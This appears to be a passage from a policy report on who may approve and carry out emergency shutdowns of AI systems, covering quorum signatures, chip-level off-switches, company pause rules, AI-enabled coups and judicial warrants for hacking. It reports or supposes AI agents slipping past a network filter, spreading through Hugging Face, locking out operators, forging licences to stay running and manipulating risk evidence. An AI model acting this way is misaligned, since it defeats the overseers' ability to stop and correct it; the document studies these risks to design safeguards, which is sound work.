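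One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1, but a line through that point can start from any secret from 0 to 10. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 10, and a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 9. The random choice makes every slope equally likely. A three-of-five rule uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems replace 11 with a number of nearly 80 digits, so that nobody can try every possible secret.

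Shamir's basic scheme has two weaknesses. A dishonest holder can submit a false share. If the second holder gave 3 instead of 2, the calculation would produce 6 without showing who had lied. Later versions let holders check one another's shares. More seriously, the holders must reassemble the secret on a machine before they can use it. Whoever controls that machine can keep a copy and later use the power alone, even though the law requires two people.

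Threshold signatures solve this second problem. A digital signature is a number that the signer calculates from a message and a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In a threshold scheme, each holder uses their own share of the secret key to make a partial signature, and a computer combines the partial signatures into a complete one without assembling the key. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so that no one person ever knows the whole key.

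The same small numbers show why this is possible. Let "signing" mean multiplying the message by the secret, modulo 11. The correct signature on message 4 is 7 × 4 = 28, which becomes 6. The first holder calculates 10 × 4 = 40, which becomes 7, and the second calculates 2 × 4 = 8. Combining these results as before gives 2 × 7 − 8 = 6, the correct signature, and neither holder has told the other their share. This toy version is unsafe because anyone could divide 8 by 4 to recover the second share. Real schemes use operations that are easy to perform and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

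A simpler alternative is a multisignature, where each approver has a separate key and the lock opens once it has enough valid signatures. It takes more space, but it shows who approved. Many threshold schemes instead produce a single signature that looks the same whichever key holders took part. Hamilton's complaint that shared decisions let people hide from blame would apply to those schemes, unless a separate tamper-evident record named the signers.

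Firms that hold cryptocurrency for customers already often split signing power between several devices or people. ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, keeps that system's master signing key in sealed equipment at two American sites. At each site, at least three of seven volunteer card-holders must take part before staff can use the key. In April 2020 the pandemic kept most of the volunteers at home, so several sent staff the physical keys to their deposit boxes, and ICANN signed nine months' worth of material instead of the usual three. This kept the naming system working, but for a day staff held the keys of volunteers who were meant to act as a check on staff.

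### Keys for AI chips

Several proposals would apply the same idea to the chips that run AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a cryptographic licence lets a chip perform a set amount of work. When the chip has used up the licence, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator gets a new one. The "operating license" that CNAS proposed in 2024 is similar.

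The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, would sit throughout each chip, and each would control some simple function that the chip can't do without. A block would go through the following cycle:

1. It starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
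3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance, and the block stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging it. According to Petrie, 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of the area of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie also suggests mixing several block designs that rely on different kinds of cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock every block. This is another defence against common-cause failure.

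The design stops a chip by withholding permission to run, since no signal is certain to reach a stolen chip in a shielded building. If *k* of *n* signatures are needed to keep the chips running, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals will stop them, so requiring more signatures for a licence makes a shutdown easier. One of Aarne and Petrie's options requires a licence from only one of several major states, so all of those states would have to refuse before a chip stopped.

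Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a system that would be very easy to stop. In *d/acc* (January 2025), an essay on developing defensive technology faster than dangerous technology, he suggested that industrial AI hardware should run only if three major international bodies all signed their approval every week. Any one of them could stop it by withholding its signature, and at least one should have no military affiliation. He wanted to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became critically dangerous. He would turn to this only if making companies legally liable for harm proved too weak.

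Any one of Buterin's three bodies could stop all the hardware, either by refusing to sign or by accident. As an illustration, if each body missed its signature in one week out of 500, through a strike, a technical fault or a quarrel, about 27 per cent of years would have at least one unplanned stop. A two-of-three rule would cut that to less than 0.1 per cent, but then a deliberate stop would need two bodies to refuse. Under Buterin's scheme, restarting would also need all three signatures, so one body could easily prolong a shutdown.

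In Buterin's scheme the same signatures would unlock every device, so nobody could license one company and refuse another, and armies could not easily obtain exemptions. This would protect strongly against the favouritism critics saw in the Fable order. It would also make the switch useless for most incidents, because stopping one runaway agent would mean stopping industrial AI hardware everywhere. Petrie's licences are specific to each chip, so an authority could act narrowly, but it could also single out a company it disliked.

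Neither scheme would stop a chip quickly. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a broken connection does not cut off legitimate users, and Buterin's signatures would last a week. A chip with a fresh licence would have kept running throughout the 13 hours in which the July agents spread through Hugging Face. Withholding licences might work for a slow emergency, such as stolen chips or a dangerous training project that takes months, but in a fast one somebody would still have to cut the power or the network.

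Other proposals concern the start of training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "multiparty control", in which chips would begin a frontier training run only after every party had cryptographically approved the workload. This could prevent a dangerous model from being created, but approval before training would not help with a finished model that misbehaves.

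Most of this has not been built. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and gives multiparty control of training runs the lowest grade, "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype or settled who would choose the signatories, how they would manage their keys or what should happen if one does not reply. Ansari rates off-switches built into chips one grade higher, as plausible but still in need of research. Some of the parts already exist. The H100 has keys fixed in it at the factory and can check that its internal software carries a valid signature, and Intel has sold processors with features that a customer can unlock later. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use.

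### The switch as a target

A mechanism that can stop many AI systems at once is valuable to anyone who wants to do harm. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that the House bill would create new dangers for the infrastructure the American economy depends on. It recommends rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead. The piece opens with a scenario in which an AI locks out its operators by changing the passwords on its servers. That is a fair reason to doubt that a switch would always work, but a weaker reason to have no switch, since testing and resilience may also fail.

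How much a quorum helps depends on whether an attacker wants to trigger the switch or prevent its use. To trigger a three-of-five switch, an attacker has to steal three keys, which is harder if the keyholders use different equipment and keep it offline. Preventing its use also requires destroying or blocking three keys. Under a five-of-five rule, losing one key disables the switch, which is another reason to avoid requiring unanimity.

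Chips that stop without a licence have a different weakness. An attacker could disable them permanently by destroying every copy of the licensing keys, as Petrie acknowledges. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places and emergency ways to deliver licences, including by hand. An AI system acting to keep itself running would instead try to obtain or forge a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats forged licences as a key risk. If the signature scheme is secure, forging a licence would require stealing the signing keys, so a quorum helps here too. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a successful theft.

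The objection is strongest against a central switch that can shut down every system. A shutdown order that a company's engineers carry out by hand gives an attacker much less to seize. Someone could still send the company a forged order, and frightened staff might obey it. Digital signatures would help prevent this immediately, without new chips. The law could require valid signatures from three of five named approvers on every order, and the company could check them in seconds before shutting down the model.

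Cryptographic keys can control only equipment designed to require them. The chips already in data centres have no quorum locks, and a country outside an agreement could go on making chips without them. Buterin expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, so he regards his scheme as a way to gain time.

The same limit applies to the government. A lock on a chip cannot stop police officers from entering a data centre and pulling out the cables. An agency whose hacking tools require four signatures could also build a second set that requires none. A signature proves that someone used a key, but it doesn't show whether the keyholder had seen the evidence or feared dismissal for refusing. The law therefore has to make orders without enough signatures invalid and punish officials who act on them anyway.

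## Limits on what a company or an AI system may decide alone

Quorum and signature requirements restrain officials who issue orders, but the company that runs a model can stop it, restart it or publish its weights without an order. It can also refuse an order from someone else or delay carrying it out. The company's own rules mostly determine who inside it may do these things.

### Who decides inside a company

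The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and these two people decide whether the report is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that elects some of its directors.

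The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger rivals already pose. A veto makes sense here because a company in a race can make that argument about almost any model.

The officer's approval is a weaker check because the procedure has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, who runs the company the officer works for. Other provisions make a bad decision harder to hide. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. None of these people can stop a release by objecting.

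At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but it only advises, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group may recommend anything from releasing a model to testing it further. The board's Safety and Security Committee is the stronger check, since OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release over safety concerns. The chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee that month, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The same article notes that the framework does not name the advisory group's members, so outsiders cannot judge how free they are to disagree with Altman.

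In May OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, by August the company had dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored those risks, and given its duties to other groups. The formal powers may not have changed, but an advisory group depends on staff who can examine a model for it, and moving those staff into teams with other priorities could weaken its advice.

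The clearest two-person rules concern access to a model's weights. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan under which nobody would have standing access to them, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). An employee would need a hardware security key, a written reason and a colleague's approval, and would get only temporary access. These steps would protect against a thief or a rogue engineer, but a colleague who approves routine access has no say in what the company does with the model. The February version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends more for the whole industry, stating that once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, developers will probably need controls that stop even the chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own.

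Publishing a model's weights should be subject to the strictest rule, because the company cannot recall them. Yet American law did not require OpenAI to get outside approval before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

### Freedom to pause and the pauses of 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the February policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

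Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

Both companies used that freedom within months. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, the company reports in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August.

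In late September OpenAI announced a much broader pause on training and testing its most capable models and on running them with software tools. The Press Trust of India traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press links it to agents that had probed U.S. government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

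These pauses weaken the claim that one company cannot slow down alone, though a company gives up much less in a few weeks than in an open-ended halt. The companies needed nobody's permission to stop, and the law should continue to let them act alone on measures that mainly affect their own work. Restarting after a serious incident is different, because the company loses by waiting while others bear much of the risk. OpenAI used its own confidence as the test for resuming. A law could bar a restart until an outside reviewer has seen the evidence and agreed, and give the reviewer a short deadline to reply.

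Stopping a product that hospitals or power companies use would also need some limit, such as a duty to warn them and keep a reduced service running where that is safe. A company should have no special right to enter other people's machines to retrieve its own agent. It knows the agent best, but it also has a strong interest in removing evidence of its mistakes.

### Alarm, adviser and executor

An AI system can raise the alarm, advise the people who must approve a measure, or carry out the measure. It can take over the decision in any of these roles, even if the law reserves the decision for people.

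An AI system that raises alarms controls which incidents people consider. If it stays silent, the approvers never meet. If the rule is to pause unless someone disproves the alarm in time, as in OpenAI's 30-minute rule, every alarm on a busy night may lead to a pause because staff can't check them quickly enough. People and at least one unrelated monitoring system should have their own ways to raise an alarm. Staff should also examine a random sample of the activity that the AI passed as harmless, since otherwise nobody will learn what it misses.

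A model's advice is harder to guard against because it can look like help. Suppose five approvers each receive the same model's summary of 70,000 log entries, with a recommendation to shut down a rival company's system. If the summary omits a crucial entry, all five may make the same mistake, whatever quorum the rules require. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and developers often train models on similar data.

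Anthropic's February policy raises the worse possibility that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments while also being good at deception. Anyone using their analysis would then have to consider that an AI might have manipulated much of the key evidence. A model should not be the main source of advice on whether to shut down that model or a closely related one.

At least one approver should work from the original records with human analysts. The others could write down a provisional view before they see the AI's recommendation. Drills should include some recommendations that are deliberately wrong, as airports test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons. If the approvers accept nearly all of these, the AI is in effect deciding alone.

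An AI that carries out an order gains power from whatever the order leaves open. An order to "remove the agent from affected systems" lets the AI decide which systems count as affected, whether to delete or copy files, and when the job is done. A human technician has the same discretion but works slowly enough for someone to intervene. The order should list the machines, the permitted actions and a finishing time, and the AI's access rights should match that list. If the AI finds an infected machine that isn't listed, it should have to stop and ask. If the target is also an AI, the operators need a way to cut the target's power or network access without relying on any model's cooperation.

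If the same AI system detected threats, reported them and carried out the approved response, it could describe a threat in alarming terms and then act on the resulting approval. Using separate systems for these roles, run by teams that do not share a manager, would make this less likely.

### Losing the officials who could refuse

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), O'Keefe (2026) argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain the executive because their values differ from the president's. They also have their own duty to obey the law and fewer protections from prosecution than he has. An AI, by contrast, could obey every order. It would not fear prison or disgrace, and copies of it could replace whole departments and act together.

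*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the same reasoning to seizures of power. Someone who wants to take over a state has always needed many people to help, and any of them might refuse or warn others. The report identifies three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

- Leaders could replace staff with systems that are openly loyal to them.
- An insider could build a secret loyalty into a system that others then adopt.
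- A small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself.

A secret loyalty is especially dangerous for an emergency power because the system might behave perfectly in tests and routine work.

Breaking into thousands of computers used to require a team of specialists, any of whom might have asked to see a warrant. If one official can direct AI agents to do it, no specialist is there to ask. The law would have to replace that check, for example by requiring a human operator who can stop the operation and is protected from dismissal for doing so.

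Human refusal is an unreliable check. In 1973 Bork carried out Nixon's order after two superiors had resigned over it, and in 1942 the army removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast with little resistance. An AI system that refused every plainly unlawful order would sometimes do better than people have.

### An AI that obeys the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, argues that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse when their users, including officials, tell them to break those laws. It warns that the alternative is "AI henchmen" that are loyal to their principals and indifferent to the law.

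The main difficulty is deciding whose interpretation of the law the AI should follow. In February 2025 President Trump ordered executive-branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's opinions on legal questions as controlling. An AI built to accept the same opinions would refuse only what the president considered unlawful. In June it would have accepted Lutnick's view that use of Fable was an export, although several lawyers found that view weak. If the developer chose the interpretation instead, a private company would gain a veto over the government. Courts are the natural authority, but they have not ruled on most of the questions that a new kind of emergency raises.

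Some laws are also unjust. After *Korematsu*, an AI that followed the courts would have treated the removal of Japanese Americans as lawful. An AI that strictly refused to break the law could also fail to act when it should, as in Locke's example of pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

An AI that carries out emergency measures could refuse any intrusive order that lacks the required signatures, has no end date or covers machines outside an approved list. This rule is much simpler than "obey the law", because software can check each condition without interpreting constitutional law. In doubtful cases, the AI could stop and refer the question to someone the official giving the order cannot dismiss.

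O'Keefe accepts that obedience to law is insufficient, because the law has gaps and clever systems will be good at finding them. He proposes that Congress ban certain AI systems from the government functions most open to abuse unless it has approved the particular deployment. Criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations are his main candidates. The process would work as follows:

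1. An agency develops and tests a system, which needs no prior approval.
2. The president sends Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its users and its permitted uses.
3. Congress negotiates changes and passes an ordinary law that allows that deployment.
4. The ban continues to apply to every other system, with penalties for officials and suppliers who wilfully break it.

Under this design, the ban is the default. The president needs a new law to lift it, and Congress can block a system by doing nothing, so the design does not rely on the kind of one-house veto that the Supreme Court rejected in *Chadha*. Congress could add the government's AI hacking tools to the list. Congress would then approve the tools, but someone else would still have to approve each break-in.

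The strongest objection, which O'Keefe acknowledges, is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. It might block useful systems for partisan reasons or approve bad ones without understanding them. He would give Congress a new research office with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. That might help members ask better questions, but it would not make either party more willing to agree. Approved software also changes constantly, so the law would have to specify which updates need a new vote. Requiring votes on too many updates would delay security repairs, while requiring too few would let an agency turn an approved system into a substantially different one.

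### A government-run project

If the government built the most advanced AI itself, the official who could order a shutdown and the developer who had to carry it out might have the same superior. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers this case without recommending it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.

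Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run in an emergency by calling one designated person, whose only task would be to carry out the instruction. The job would rotate among senior staff, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The employee who called might then have to justify the halt within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board of civilian technical experts would make the final decision on whether to extend the pause or resume training.

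The president could also order an immediate halt alone. Before the project could resume, the technical teams would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Making it harder to resume than to halt suits a training run, which the project can usually restart with little loss. It would suit a public service less well, because a minority of the board could keep the service off while its users suffered.

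Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea partly from Toyota, where any worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord. She recognises that a saboteur could abuse such a right. One alternative would let staff only request a pause, subject to rapid review, but this could be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes. An hour's delay from a false alarm seems acceptable, provided the same person cannot keep raising false alarms.

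The board is the weakest part of the plan. It is modelled partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The plan predates *Slaughter*, which probably lets a president dismiss members who vote against resuming. The supermajority should be a fixed number of votes so that dismissals don't lower it.

The project would also limit the authority of AI systems that do research and how much they could speed up its work. If they made development 30 times faster, Hastings-Woodhouse notes, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. AI could do some of the reviewing, and she would let the project's risk team use its models for forecasting if the board approved. That would raise the problem of the AI adviser again, because the project would be relying on its own models to judge the danger of its next one.

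### Human control and automatic defence

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment with no inspections or penalties, and it does not legally bind Biden's successor, who took office two months later.

The wording covers the final decision but does not exclude AI from the warning systems that inform it. A president could make the final decision personally and still base it entirely on a machine error, such as a false alarm like the one in 1979.

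The case for letting software act without approval is strongest in cyber defence, where an attack may do its damage before anyone reads the alert. Stock markets offer a mild precedent. American exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close. The exchanges publish the trigger beforehand, and the halt is brief and applies only to their own markets.

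False alarms limit how drastic an automatic measure can be. Suppose a detector monitors a million sessions a day, one of which is a real attack. If it catches the attack but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other sessions, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms along with the real one. Acting on every alarm makes sense only if doing so prevents more than about 1,000 times as much harm in the real case as it causes in each false one. Blocking a single session for ten minutes could meet that condition, but disconnecting a data centre that hospitals rely on almost certainly could not.

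A second detector with the same error rate would reduce false alarms to about one a day if the two detectors' errors were independent. Half of the joint alarms would then be real, which would justify stronger measures.

The people who authorise an automatic defence can also limit the damage from repeated errors, for example by letting it isolate at most 50 machines in an hour unless a person approves more. The defence should preserve evidence, alert a named person at once and restore access after a set time unless someone extends the block. It should also act only on systems whose owners have agreed to it. Counterattacks fail that last condition, and they depend on knowing who the attacker is. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face took several days to identify the attacker, and an automatic counterattack might first have hit machines belonging to Modal's customer or another victim.

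## Court approval and court review of intrusive measures

The owner of a computer that an AI agent has taken over may not know the agent is there, and so can hardly object before officials enter the computer. The agent's developer may not care what happens to a stranger's files. In most democracies, a judge is supposed to protect the owner.

Judges can approve or review intrusive measures under three models. Under a warrant system, officials need a judge's approval before they begin. Under urgent confirmation, they may begin on their own authority but must stop if a judge does not approve the measure within a fixed time. Under review on request, a court examines the measure only if someone affected by it sues.

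Suppose officials wrongly believe that a rogue agent is running on a hospital's server. A judge who reads the warrant application might notice whose server it is and refuse before any harm is done. A judge who first sees the case three days after the break-in can order the officials to leave the server and destroy their copies, but they may already have read the patients' records. A court that hears a lawsuit two years later can award damages and warn officials not to do it again, but only if the hospital finds out about the break-in and can afford to sue.

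### Warrants to clean other people's computers

American judges have already approved break-ins roughly like those a government might want to use against a runaway agent. In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, which many organisations use for email, and planted web shells (small scripts that let an intruder return and run commands) on thousands of servers. Microsoft published fixes in March, but hundreds of American servers still had web shells in April. On 9 April a federal magistrate judge in Texas gave the FBI a warrant to remove them without first telling the owners.

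The FBI connected to each server through the web shell, copied the shell as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it. It did not look for other malicious software or repair the original flaw, so hackers could have broken into the same server again. It tried to notify the owners afterwards.

A 2016 change to the federal rules made this possible. Until then, a magistrate judge could generally authorise searches only in one court district. Rule 41 now allows a single warrant to cover hacked computers in five or more districts, and agents have at most 14 days to carry it out.

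In December 2023 the FBI used another warrant against a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, that Chinese state hackers were using to hide their attacks on American infrastructure. Most of the devices were old Cisco and Netgear routers in homes and small offices. The FBI deleted the malicious software from hundreds of routers and blocked them from reconnecting to the hackers, after first testing the procedure on the same models. An owner could undo the block by restarting the router, but this also left it open to reinfection.

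In both cases the judge could see quite precisely what would happen, because the FBI knew which malicious software it was looking for and would send the same few commands to every machine. An AI agent would be harder to describe in a warrant because it can rename its files, change its methods and store its notes among the owner's documents. If officials cannot describe the target precisely, the judge could authorise them to disconnect the agent and preserve the evidence, but require further permission to delete anything.

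Both warrants also covered only computers in the United States. An American judge can make a break-in abroad lawful under American law, but not under the law of the country where the computer is.

### Approval by a minister and a judge

Britain requires two approvals for hacking, which its law calls "equipment interference", and for several other intrusive powers. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) defines this "double lock" as approval by a Secretary of State and then by a Judicial Commissioner. The commissioners are current or former senior judges. When the police want to hack a device, a chief constable or another senior officer usually gives the first approval instead of a minister.

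Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner reviews the minister's conclusion that a measure is necessary and proportionate. If the commissioner refuses approval, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the judicial commissioners, to reconsider, but cannot try another commissioner instead. Unless overturned, a refusal therefore stops the measure, which an independent veto must be able to do.

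The commissioners' jobs are fairly secure. They serve three-year terms, and the prime minister can normally remove one early only if both houses of Parliament agree. Their budget is less secure because it comes from the Home Secretary, who also signs many of the warrants they review. According to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), published by their supporting office, IPCO, the allocation for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before. IPCO had already reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work. A minister could weaken the check without dismissing anyone if underfunding left commissioners too little time to read the files.

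Japan has a newer system for countering attacks over the internet. Its active cyber defence laws came into force on 1 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. They let the police and the Self-Defence Forces enter hostile servers and neutralise them, for example by deleting the attacker's programs. The programme's use of communications data to find attackers starts only in autumn 2027, according to Jiji Press' *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始*.

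The approving body is an independent commission, not a court, although its head is Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court. The government set it up in April, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Launches Active Cyberdefense Program*. The procedure appears in the bill that amended the police and defence laws, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*. As submitted to parliament, it works as follows for the police:

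1. A specially designated officer finds traffic or files that are being used in an attack, or seem to be, and concludes that serious harm to life, health or property is likely without urgent action.
2. If the officer has no good reason to think the computer is in Japan, the police must consult the foreign minister.
3. The officer asks the commission for approval and includes the result of that consultation.
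4. If the commission agrees, the officer can order the computer's administrator to act or can enter the computer over the network.
5. After entering, the officer must tell the administrator without delay, unless the administrator cannot be found or the notice would get in the way of preventing harm.

The foreign minister can only advise, whereas the commission has a veto. When the prime minister orders the military to respond to a highly organised attack from abroad, the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, must also request the operation or consent to it. A cabinet minister chairs that body, so its consent is a weaker check on the prime minister than Kondo's.

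Foreign computers will probably be the usual target. Japanese police traced 99.4 per cent of the attack-related traffic they observed in 2024 to foreign addresses, according to *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), by Japan's National Cybersecurity Office. Under the National Security Council's guideline on the new powers, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), senior ministers must discuss an overall plan before any operation abroad. This should keep the police from accidentally causing a diplomatic incident, but the ministers who adopt the plan also have a reason to want it carried out. The commission's independence matters most in these cases, and the system is too new to have any record of refusals.

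The bill refers to the harmful traffic and files and does not require officials to know who is behind an attack, so the police could probably use the power against an AI agent that no human was directing.

### Acting first and asking a judge later

Britain, the United States and Japan all let officials act before getting independent approval if waiting would be too dangerous. The American court in the table, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approves surveillance of suspected spies, terrorists and other foreign agents. The Chief Justice selects its 11 members from among ordinary federal judges.

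| Power | Who can start it | Deadline | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| British hacking or interception | Usually a minister or, for police hacking, a police chief | A commissioner must decide by the end of the third working day after the warrant is issued | The measure must stop, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they obtained |
| American foreign-intelligence surveillance | The Attorney General, who must tell a judge at the time | The government must apply to the court within seven days | Surveillance must stop, with strict limits on the use of what it produced |
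| Japanese server neutralisation | A designated police officer or soldier | Officials must notify the commission "promptly" | The commission can recommend changes but cannot cancel the measure |

These deadlines are long for an AI incident. The attack on Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July and ended on the 13th. If a British minister had signed an urgent hacking warrant on the 11th, a judicial commissioner would have had until at least Wednesday 15 July to decide on it. By then, the commissioner could still have ordered officials to destroy the data they had copied, but could hardly have prevented any of their hacking.

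Urgent warrants are also common. IPCO counted 3,028 targeted hacking warrants in 2024, of which 565 (nearly one in five) were urgent, and 3,058 targeted interception warrants, of which 264 were urgent. Many of these cases were probably genuine emergencies, such as kidnappings, but an exception used this often needs to be drafted as carefully as the main rule.

Japan's exception is the loosest of the three. It applies when an attack on an important computer is already under way, or when some other special reason leaves no time for approval. A spreading AI agent would almost always qualify. Officers have no fixed deadline for notifying the commission, and the commission cannot cancel the measure, so officers lose little by claiming urgency. Japan could fix this quite easily by giving the commission 24 hours to confirm or end each urgent operation.

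A legislature could also limit what officials may do in an emergency before they reach a judge. It could allow them only to block the agent's network connection, which is usually reversible, as it was with the routers. Reading or deleting the owner's files would need a warrant, which an on-call judge might grant within an hour or two.

### Canada's nine-day emergency and four years of litigation

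When no law requires a judge to confirm a measure, the courts may take years to rule on it. On 14 February 2022 Canada's government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, because truck drivers and others protesting against coronavirus rules had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. Its emergency regulations banned some public gatherings and required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved in them, without a court order. Banks froze about 280 accounts. The government revoked the declaration after nine days.

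Civil liberties groups sued almost at once. The government argued that the case was pointless because the emergency was over. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court decided to hear it anyway, and ruled that the declaration was unreasonable because the situation did not meet the Act's definition of a national emergency. He also found that parts of the regulations violated freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision in January 2026, nearly four years after the emergency ended.

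The ruling could not undo the days protesters spent without access to their money. It did establish that the Act's definition limits future governments, and it may help people who claim compensation. A judgment this late on an AI shutdown would be useful mainly as guidance for the next shutdown. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the Fable order had the same problem on a smaller scale, since Commerce withdrew the order within a week.

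The delay did give Mosley a fuller record than the cabinet had. He acknowledged that he had at first leaned towards the government's side and might have agreed with the decision had he been present when it was made. A public inquiry under another judge, Paul Rouleau, had concluded in February 2023, with some reluctance, that the cabinet had met the legal threshold. If two experienced judges can disagree after months of evidence, a judge with one hour will sometimes get it wrong. That is a reason to keep the first approval short and review the case again soon, when more facts are available.

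### How often judges refuse

Critics have long called the American surveillance court a rubber stamp. The Washington Times (2018) reports that it rejected only 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years. The latest figures seem to support the charge. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) says that in 2025 the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and that the court approved them all.

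However, the government has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, and the court can object at that stage. The same document gives the court administration's figures, which count the drafts, including those for physical searches:

| Result for proposed applications in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
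| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

About four in ten drafts therefore changed or failed. Some never became final applications, because the government withdraws a draft if it learns the court will refuse it. James Boasberg, who served on the court, gave a similar defence in Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. He said about 20 per cent of applications need changes, and that judges ask, for example, how the agency knows that the person using a computer is the target and not his wife.

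A difference in what was counted may also explain part of an apparent change in the court's behaviour. In 2017 the court denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part, which the press reported as a record. Those numbers came from the court administration, which counts draft applications, whereas the older totals probably left out many drafts that the government had quietly dropped.

British refusals are rarer still. In 2024 the Judicial Commissioners refused 13 of the roughly 7,200 requests they had the power to refuse, or fewer than two in a thousand. Eight of the 13 were for targeted hacking. The commissioners asked for more information in another 93 cases and approved most of them after the applicant explained or revised the request. Ministers and their lawyers may reject weak requests before a commissioner sees them, and the British count leaves out changes that officials make to a draft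 on their own, so the low figure doesn't show that British judges are more lenient than American ones.

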